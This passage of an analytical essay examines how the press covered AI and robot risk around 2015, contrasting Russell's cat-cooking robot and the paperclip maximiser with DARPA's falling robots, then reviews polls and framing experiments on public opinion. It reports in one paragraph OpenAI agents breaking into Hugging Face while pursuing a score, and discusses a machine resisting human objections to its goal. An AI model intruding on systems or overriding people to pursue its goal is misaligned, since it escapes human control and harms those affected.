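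This robot knows that the children are hungry, the fridge is empty and a cat is made of meat, but it has not learned what the cat means to the family. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, Russell writes that the robot fails to realise that the cat's "sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value". The cleaning robot that Davis and Marcus imagined makes a different mistake by treating the cat as clutter. More facts about animals might stop the cleaning robot from putting the cat on a shelf, but they would not stop Russell's robot from cooking it, and knowing more recipes would make the problem worse.

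Russell also seems to have expected the headline. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* describes him lecturing in front of a screen that read "Deranged Robot Cooks Kitty for Family Dinner". The parody is good because "deranged" suggests that the robot had broken down, as "berserk" did for the gun at Lohatla, when the robot was doing its job of feeding the children. Readers would probably look for a malfunction and not ask who had chosen the robot's goal.

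He thought the market would help, because people would stop buying household robots after one or two had cooked a family's cat. Reputation would strongly restrain manufacturers here, since the family would know which company made the robot. It would not protect the girl with the ice cream, who isn't a customer.

### "Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away"

John Markoff of *The New York Times*, who had written the front-page story about Asilomar in 2009, used this same incompetence in machines to reassure readers six years later. Markoff (2015) began *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* with the agile robots in recent films and the warnings of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, then wrote, "Not so fast." His evidence was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for rescue robots run by the Pentagon's research agency, whose final was about to take place in California. The robots would have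 an hour for eight tasks that a person could probably finish in less than ten minutes, and he expected them to fail at many.

He concluded that nobody needed to worry about a Terminator "anytime soon", and the evidence supports him. None of the robots was autonomous. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, told him that machine perception had made extraordinary progress in five years, but that there had been little progress in "cognition", which robots need to plan and to be truly independent.

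The article is weaker as an answer to the people it names. Markoff described them as alarmed about "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". In the remarks he quoted, neither Hawking nor Gates mentioned self-awareness or malice, and only Musk's line about summoning a demon comes close. The state of robots in 2015 could suggest that the "full" AI Hawking feared was a long way off, but not that it would be safe. Such an AI also would not need to be able to walk to outsmart financial markets.

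Markoff also reported that in DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, none got further than seven miles along a 150-mile course. A year later a Stanford team won the $2 million prize. He mentioned the races partly to show that driving on an open road was an easier problem than the new contest, which is true, but they also further weaken the reassurance, because one year's poor results can predict little about the next.

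The robotics trade press welcomed the argument. In *Two critiques of media about our future with robots*, Tobe (2015) praised Markoff for bringing "some common sense" to the subject and complained that alarmist headlines often didn't match what the experts had said. The coverage of the January letter shows that the complaint was fair. Tobe had also co-founded a stock index of robotics companies, so he had a reason to want readers to stay calm.

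### The robots fall over

About two dozen teams competed in DARPA's robotics challenge on 5 and 6 June. Markoff (2015), in *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize*, reported that robots "collapsed through doorways", fell backwards off short staircases and keeled over while reaching for a valve. The Washington Times (2015) reported that only three teams' robots finished the course. Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, quoted Pratt as saying of the robots, "These things are incredibly dumb. They're mostly just puppets."

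Many outlets that had not covered the contest closely based their stories on a video of the falls from IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Hamacher (2015), in *We're not doomed*, repeated the technology site Engadget's verdict that "the robot apocalypse is not here yet". Digital Trends' *The robot apocalypse is a ways off* recommended the video to lovers of slapstick. The Washington Times reporter wrote, more cautiously, that if a Terminator apocalypse came, it would not come from the robots in this contest.

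The falls show very little about whether machines have common sense, because human operators in a garage, who presumably did have it, made all the important decisions. The falls had more to do with balance, grip and a radio link that DARPA had deliberately made unreliable.

Some writers warned against taking comfort from the video. Kedmey and Fitzpatrick (2015) wrote "Laugh while you can" in *Watch the world's most nimble robots suffer spectacular faceplants* and pointed out that driverless cars had also looked ridiculous in 2004. The engineer Brad Templeton, in Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015), asked readers to look at the trend, since eighteen months earlier the robots had worn safety tethers and needed much more remote control.

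The trend is harder to interpret than Templeton suggests, because the organisers had made several tasks easier. Sofge (2015), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was a Bust*, compared the final with the original 2012 plan. Four stairs had replaced a ladder, and the robots cut a small hole instead of breaking through a concrete wall. Sofge was also unhappy that most people had heard only about the falls. His father-in-law, the only person he knew who had noticed the contest, remembered only that the Pentagon had held one "where a bunch of robots fell down".

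### How both arguments can be right

The alarming argument has three premises:

1. The machine often fails to understand what it is dealing with or what its actions will lead to.
2. Somebody gives it a job in which such failures injure people.
3. Nobody checks its actions in time.

It follows that the machine will cause accidents. The reassuring argument also has three:

1. To take control from people, a machine would have to plan, improvise and overcome resistance.
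2. It would need common sense to do so.
3. Today's machines have hardly any.

Today's machines lack common sense, so they will not take control. Headline writers who announced that "we're not doomed" also had to assume that machines would stay this way for a long time, which a video of falling robots can't show.

The arguments are compatible because they concern different dangers. A machine that lacks common sense is less likely to take over and more likely to cause accidents. Markoff's article doesn't rebut Sharkey, who never claimed that robots would rebel, and the example of the girl with the ice cream gives no reason to fear that they will. Journalists made the two arguments look like rival opinions by treating "Should we be afraid of robots?" as a single question.

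A fairly competent machine can still cause more accidents than a hopeless one, because nobody gives the hopeless one anything important to do. Suppose that one delivery robot makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 100 encounters with pedestrians, and another in one of every 100,000. In a trial of 10,000 encounters, the worse robot would make about 100 mistakes, and its maker would abandon it. The better robot would have about a 90 percent chance of making none. If its maker then put 1,000 of them on the streets, each meeting 500 people a day, they would make about five dangerous mistakes every day.

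The most dangerous period may come when machines are good enough for people to trust them. Davis and Marcus explained that such a period is likely because progress is quick on the common cases, which make up any short trial, and slow on the rare ones. They also noted that partial success is acceptable in many applications. For example, a bad translation of a holiday menu hurts nobody.

### Ignorance, immorality and the wrong goal

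Journalists often used "common sense" for faults that need different remedies.

| Fault | Example | What more knowledge would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of common sense | A robot takes an ice cream for a gun | Reduce the danger |
| Lack of morality | A robot recognises a child beside its target and fires anyway | Little, unless the robot also gives weight to the child's life |
| Wrongly specified goal | A machine told to maximise paperclips uses up everything else | Probably increase the danger |

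Sharkey's article describes both of the first two faults. His ice cream example is about recognising things. He also objected that no robot could measure whether suffering was disproportionate, and even a robot with perfect eyesight would still have to make that moral judgement. Morality is also separate from having the right goal. If a dictator orders a massacre and his weapons carry it out exactly, they have enough common sense and the goal he intended, but the massacre is still immoral.

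The paperclip example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Russell retold it in two ways. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, which *Wired*'s website reprinted, somebody says "Make some paperclips" and the machine turns the planet into "a vast junkyard of paperclips". The word "some" makes this sound like a misunderstanding, since anyone with common sense would stop after a box or two. Russell's essay for the website Edge is closer to Bostrom's argument. There, the machine's only goal is "maximizing the number of paper clips", so it has not misunderstood its instructions, and it must understand the world very well to invent incredible technologies in pursuit of that goal.

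Even there, Russell called the machine's decisions "just plain dumb". He reasoned that we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works, and that we should expect the same of machines. We would certainly say that someone who melted down the family car for paperclips lacked common sense. But "dumb" could mislead newspaper readers, who had just seen the DARPA video and might associate the word with machines that fall over.

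A common objection is that a machine clever enough to convert the planet would realise that nobody wanted it to. It probably would, but the argument for the risk assumes that the machine would keep its goal anyway and treat people's objections as an obstacle. That assumption is reasonable for a program built to maximise one fixed number, though engineers don't have to build machines that way. Russell himself proposed machines that are unsure what people want and find out before doing anything serious.

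### What has changed since 2015

Most of the original evidence that machines lack common sense is out of date. Davis and Marcus mentioned a famous pair of sentences in which a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. Readers know from experience who "they" are in each case. Researchers turned such pairs into a standard test, and by 2019 language models were answering more than 90 percent correctly, as Davis and Marcus acknowledged in a later paper with three colleagues. Chatbots can now also translate the sentences about the electrician and the telephone into German with the right verbs.

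Davis and Marcus nevertheless maintain in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that the problem persists. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as common sense. Current models have a good deal of it if it means usually answering everyday questions sensibly. If it means handling rare situations reliably, a high average score is weak evidence, for the same reason that the delivery robot's clean trial was. The best-known evaluations of 2025 and 2026 concentrate on mathematics, programming and computer security, where answers are easy to check, and they reveal little about unusual everyday situations such as a cockroach in a wine glass. A chatbot's correct answer about the cockroach also doesn't show that a robot waiter would notice it.

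These changes have weakened the reassuring argument more. Pratt could call his robots puppets because people made their decisions, but nobody was directing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Breaking into one company is very far from taking control of a country, but it requires planning and improvisation, which Markoff's readers had been told machines could hardly do. The agents' fault was closer to the paperclip machine's than to the waiter's, and more common sense might have made them better at getting the score they were pursuing.

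The alarming argument still has the same structure, though it has lost some of its examples. A current model would very likely recognise a clear photograph of a girl holding out an ice cream. But Sharkey was worried about the smoke and confusion of a battle, and about enemies who would try to trick the robot into killing the wrong people. An army would more easily trust a weapon that had passed every test with clear photographs than the machines he called too dim to be stupid, and that weapon would also be harder to argue against.

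## What polls and experiments show about readers

The headlines of 2015 show what editors thought would interest people, but not whether anyone became more afraid of robots. Pollsters asked people about their views several times between 2012 and 2016, and researchers later ran experiments in which people read different versions of a story. The polls give a fair picture of what people would tell an interviewer, but they are much weaker evidence of why people held those views, because hardly any pollster asked what respondents had read.

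### Europeans and robots

The largest surveys were the Eurobarometer polls, which the European Commission uses to follow opinion across the European Union. The share of respondents with a positive view of robots fell from 70 percent in early 2012 to 64 percent in the next poll, and only Malta showed no decline, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015). The second poll covered 27,801 people in 28 countries. Its findings were reported in 2015, but the interviews took place in November and December 2014, according to the European Commission's archive record, *Eurobarometer 82.4* (2017). The respondents therefore can't have been reacting to the research letter of January 2015 or to the death at Volkswagen that summer.

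Interviewers first read out a description of a robot as a machine that "can assist humans in everyday tasks without constant guidance or instruction". The examples were a helper on the factory floor, a robot cleaner, and search and rescue after disasters. This framing was favourable, so someone terrified of autonomous weapons could honestly report a positive view of the robots described.

Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, added a third poll from 2017 and analysed all 80,396 interviews from the 27 countries that took part each time. They combined three questions into a score from 0 to 9, with higher scores for more favourable views. The average was 6.20 in 2012, 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017. Over five years it fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average). The change is small, but it is close to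 the 0.22 or so that deliberate attempts to change attitudes typically achieve.

People became less comfortable with some uses of robots but not others. Comfort with having a robot assist at work, also scored from 0 to 9, fell from 5.09 to 5.00 and then to 4.17, with nearly all of the drop coming after 2014. Comfort with being operated on by a robot rose slightly over the same five years. If the press had spread a general fear of machines, both scores should have fallen.

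Bad experiences with robots don't explain the decline either. In 2012, Robohub reported that 87 percent of respondents had never used a robot. By the end of 2014 about one in seven had, and 82 percent of them viewed robots positively, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. Some of that gap must exist because people who like robots are more likely to buy one. But if bad experiences were driving the decline, we would expect the growing group of users to be less positive than everyone else.

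Gnambs and Appel suggest that people see mostly the benefits of a technology while it is remote and notice the drawbacks as it gets closer. News coverage could have contributed to this shift, since most people would have learned from the news that robots were getting closer. The surveys can't test this, because each interviewed different people and the analysis includes no measure of what they read or watched. The tone of the coverage gives the idea little support. In Austria, the only European country where researchers coded coverage over the whole period, favourable articles outnumbered unfavourable ones by more than two to one.

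### Americans and artificial intelligence

The Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, less than three months after the research letter and its "harrowing headlines". Sixteen percent were very worried that AI might one day threaten humanity's existence, 28 percent were somewhat worried, and 55 percent were not too worried or not worried at all. Forty-two percent expected AI to do more harm than good to society as a whole, 11 percent expected more good than harm, and 43 percent expected equal amounts.

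Many respondents must have formed these opinions during the telephone interview. Thirty percent had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and 35 percent had heard nothing about recent developments, yet only 1 percent had no answer to the question about human existence. They had some help from an earlier question, which described AI as "computers being able to think for themselves". Martin thought newspapers had planted this image of the computer in the public mind in 1946. In this poll the interviewer supplied it, just as the interviewer had supplied the term "electronic brain" in Lee's 1963 survey.

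Of those who had heard a lot about AI, 44 percent were worried, compared with 47 percent of those who had heard nothing. If news stories were frightening people, those who followed the news should have worried more.

This counts against the claim that the press spread fear, but doesn't refute it. Only about 120 respondents had heard a lot about AI, so their figure has a margin of error of about nine points. Education also complicates the comparison. College graduates were more likely than people with a high school education or less to have heard a lot about AI (21 percent against 8), and much less likely to be worried (28 percent against 54). People who followed the news could have started out calmer and become more worried because of it, without the poll detecting the change.

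Another question produced a large gap. Forty-eight percent of people who had heard a lot thought self-driven delivery trucks were a good idea, compared with 17 percent of those who had heard nothing. The poll can't show whether the news had reassured people or whether those who like new technology read more about it.

### How the question changed the answer

Three British surveys show how much a question's wording can change the result. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported in March that 36 percent of people saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. The polling company YouGov conducted the survey for the British Science Association and received more than 2,000 responses. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) criticized the association for not linking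 to the full survey, because outsiders could not check the exact question.

Six months later YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (Curtis, 2016) reported that 38 percent chose nuclear war and 31 percent climate change. Only 5 percent chose robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). The third survey, described in International Business Times' *Rise of the Terminator?*, reminded 2,000 British adults that films and television portray intelligent robots "who malfunction and kill humans", then asked how far away this technology was.

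| Survey | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Polling Institute, United States, 2015 | Worry that AI could eventually threaten human existence | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| British Science Association, published March 2016 | AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival | 36% saw a threat |
| YouGov, Britain, September 2016 | Up to three most likely causes of extinction | 5% chose robots or AI |
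| The same poll | Dangers the government should prepare for | 27% included robots or AI |
| International Business Times, Britain | How close the technology in killer-robot films is | 62% called it likely |

The British poll results from March and September 2016 differed because the questions differed, not because opinion had collapsed. When a question covers a single danger, people can agree that it is a danger without comparing it with anything else. When they may choose only three, a person who considers AI a real threat can still leave it out in favour of nuclear war, climate change, pandemics or meteors. Both results are accurate, but "One in twenty fears AI extinction" would have been a less striking headline than the one Business Insider used.

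Calling something a threat also doesn't mean expecting it soon. YouGov reported that 2 percent of respondents in the September poll thought humanity would die out within 100 years from any cause, and 30 percent thought it never would. Few of the 36 percent in the earlier poll can therefore have expected humanity to die out soon.

The question about films is the worst of the set. It brings up a killing and then asks about technology, so someone who expects intelligent robots but not killings has no obvious way to answer. The published answers range from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which doesn't fit a question about how far away something is. The headline reported the replies as a belief that killer robots "will become reality".

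*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 test of a questionnaire on 1,300 Americans. One group was given a definition of AI and the other was not, but both answered the later questions similarly. A neutral definition probably influences answers less than a list of competing dangers or an opening line about murderous robots.

### Weapons

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned a survey of 1,000 Americans on fully autonomous weapons, and 55 percent opposed them. The 2015 American poll used a different question. Fifty-four percent thought it a bad idea to use armed drones that "distinguish between enemy combatants and civilian bystanders and decide which buildings to attack", and 40 percent thought it a good one. The question presupposes that the drone can tell a combatant from a bystander, which Noel Sharkey denied.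 Respondents who shared his doubts had to reject the premise unprompted, so the result may understate opposition.

Even so, more people in that poll objected to self-driving delivery trucks (67 percent) and robotic nurses (65 percent) than to the drones. A likely reason is that the trucks, unlike the drones, would operate where the respondents lived.

Opposition to autonomous weapons also depends on what people are told about them. In 2016, Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, published two survey experiments on Americans. People were more willing to support developing the weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups might be doing so, and much more willing to support using them when this would protect American troops. An article warning of an arms race could therefore increase support for the weapons. In Nick Bilton's column, Bonnie Docherty argued that one state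 would follow another in order to win readers over to a treaty, but Horowitz's results suggest that some may have concluded that their own country should develop the weapons quickly.

In a 2018 study, Kevin Young and Carpenter also found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, and people who already dislike such weapons may also enjoy these films.

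### One article in four versions

In her University of Delaware master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) tested news framing directly. She edited a *New York Times* article about software that recognises people's emotions into four versions, all of which began with the same description of the technology.

- A "social progress" version added benefits, such as better medical treatments.
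- A "Pandora's box" version added dangers, such as insurers raising the fees of customers who showed signs of depression.
- One version contained both sets of additions.
- The last had neither.

In March 2018, 176 students each read a randomly assigned version of the article and then answered questions about their feelings and opinions. Neither the frightening frame nor the hopeful one had a detectable effect by itself on their answers. The only significant result was an interaction, meaning that the effect of one frame depended on whether the other was present. Obozintsev concluded that students who read both frames felt more enthusiastic and hopeful than those who read only one. She suggested that admitting the dangers made the article more believable to people who already had them in mind.

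The effect is small and may be due to chance. Based on the published test statistics, it accounts for just under 3 percent of the variation in positive feelings. Obozintsev tested about a dozen outcomes for three effects each, or about three dozen tests in all. At the usual threshold, one test in twenty is significant by chance when there is no real effect, so one or two false positives would be normal. The version with both frames was also the longest, and length alone might have made a difference. A smaller problem is that the statistics imply 184 participants instead of 176.

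The experiment also does not show that framing has no effect. With about 88 students on each side of a comparison, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the whole five-year change in European opinion was half that size. Obozintsev did not check that students had read the article, and she acknowledges that it may have been too mild. The dangers it described were mostly about privacy, such as prying by insurers, and gave students little reason to worry about human survival, which was one of her questions.

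Obozintsev asked the students what came to mind when they heard or read about AI. Most mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had been given. The article was about software that reads faces, but the replies included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies".

### An experiment from 2025

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a study of three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms such as bias, or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophic risk increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried participants more throughout.

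At least over the few minutes of an experiment, people could worry about both superintelligence and nearer problems, which bears on Bart Selman's complaint that superintelligence was drawing attention away from the nearer ones. The experiment also shows that headlines alone can move opinion a little, but detecting the change takes a large enough sample, so Obozintsev's failure to find an effect on worry is less informative.

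The experiment can't show how much the headlines of 2014 moved their readers. By 2025, many participants had used a chatbot and had been reading warnings about AI for two years, whereas nearly a third of Americans in 2015 did not know the term. This difference could change the result in either direction. People with no settled opinion may be easier to sway, but a frame works by connecting ideas the reader already has, and someone who doesn't know what AI is has few ideas for a headline about it to connect. Participants in an experiment also have to look at the headline, while most people in 2014 could skip it and probably did.

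### What it would take to show that the press changed opinion

To prove that the coverage changed opinion, a researcher would need to measure opinion before and after it, preferably in the same people. The researcher would also need to know who had seen the coverage, and to separate its influence from that of films and the machines themselves.

Suppose pollsters had interviewed 1,000 people in December 2014, before the research letter was covered in the press, and a different 1,000 in February 2015, with readers of the newspapers that covered it making up half of each sample. Suppose worry rose from 30 to 42 percent among those readers and from 30 to 38 percent among everyone else. A new film or robot would have reached both groups, so the newspapers' contribution would be the difference between the two increases, or 4 points. With 500 people in each group per poll, the margin of error on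 that difference would be about 8 points. Polls of the usual size would therefore have missed a real effect of 4 points unless the pollsters interviewed the same people twice. Readers also choose their newspapers, so a frightening film might affect *Guardian* readers differently from people who read no newspaper.

None of the surveys from 2012 to 2016 comes close to this design. In the American poll, people reported how much they had heard about AI, but they were interviewed only once. The Eurobarometer measured opinion repeatedly but not exposure to news. Fast and Horvitz's check on Reddit shows that worry appeared in news coverage and on Reddit over the same years, which could happen if both were responding to the same events.

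Of the other influences on readers' worries about AI, films are the hardest to separate from press coverage. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of a list of films about AI, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. A researcher would therefore struggle to find a group that knew AI only from newspapers. The influence of the technology itself is almost as hard to separate, because a real advance produces both the news story and a reason to worry.

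A later change in British opinion shows how hard it is to separate the effect of press coverage from other causes. Between February 2022 and the early summer of 2023, the share of Britons who named robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction rose from 7 to 17 percent, while no other cause on the list gained. The timing is consistent with an effect of press coverage, since newspapers had just reported a statement by leading AI researchers that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But ChatGPT had also come out in that period, and people could have tried it and become alarmed without reading any news about AI.

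### Attention, vocabulary and attitude

The press most plausibly shaped public understanding by drawing attention to AI. When the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) repeated its 2015 questions in January 2023, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI had risen from 12 to 35 percent. Most people can hear about a laboratory's work only through some kind of media, although by 2023 nearly half were also using voice recognition every week. The same figures suggest that the press had drawn rather little attention to AI by 2015, since only 12 percent had heard a lot about it after Hawking and Musk had been in the headlines for months. None of these polls asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, so they can't show agenda setting in McCombs and Shaw's sense, and AI's 5 percent in the British list suggests that few people considered it a priority.

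The vocabulary people used suggests that films influenced them more than the press did. Obozintsev's students wrote about Skynet, but only 9 of the 64 news stories she had coded mentioned any fictional AI. Newspapers that printed Terminator pictures were mostly repeating an image their readers already had. Showing that the press had an influence would require finding people who used a phrase that newspapers had spread and films had not, such as Musk's "biggest existential threat", and no survey from the period seems to have looked for such a phrase.

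The best long series of polls on attitudes to AI shows very little change in the share of Americans who expect it to do more harm than good. That share was 39 percent when Cambridge Reports asked in 1987, 42 percent in 2015 and 41 percent in 2023. Over the same period, newspaper coverage of AI fell and then recovered, and its criticism shifted from the machines' failures to the danger that they might work too well. The share expecting more good did fall, from 20 percent in 1987 to 11 percent in 2015, as more people answered "equal amounts". People seem to have become less hopeful about AI without becoming more hostile to it, while most of the coverage that researchers counted was favourable.

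The share of people worried that intelligent machines could threaten human existence rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 55 percent in 2023. In both years, people who had heard a lot about these machines were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing.

The clearest sign that news might change an attitude comes from a narrower question in the 2023 poll, about using facial recognition to identify people entering public places such as stadiums. Seventy-one percent of those who had heard nothing about recent AI developments thought this was a good idea, compared with 45 percent of those who had heard a lot. Patrick Murray, the institute's director, guessed that the second group had seen reports that theatres were using the technology to keep out lawyers who were suing them, and that it was unreliable with some races. This is only a guess about a correlation, but those reports described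 who had done what to whom, which the vague articles about runaway machines before 2016 seldom did.
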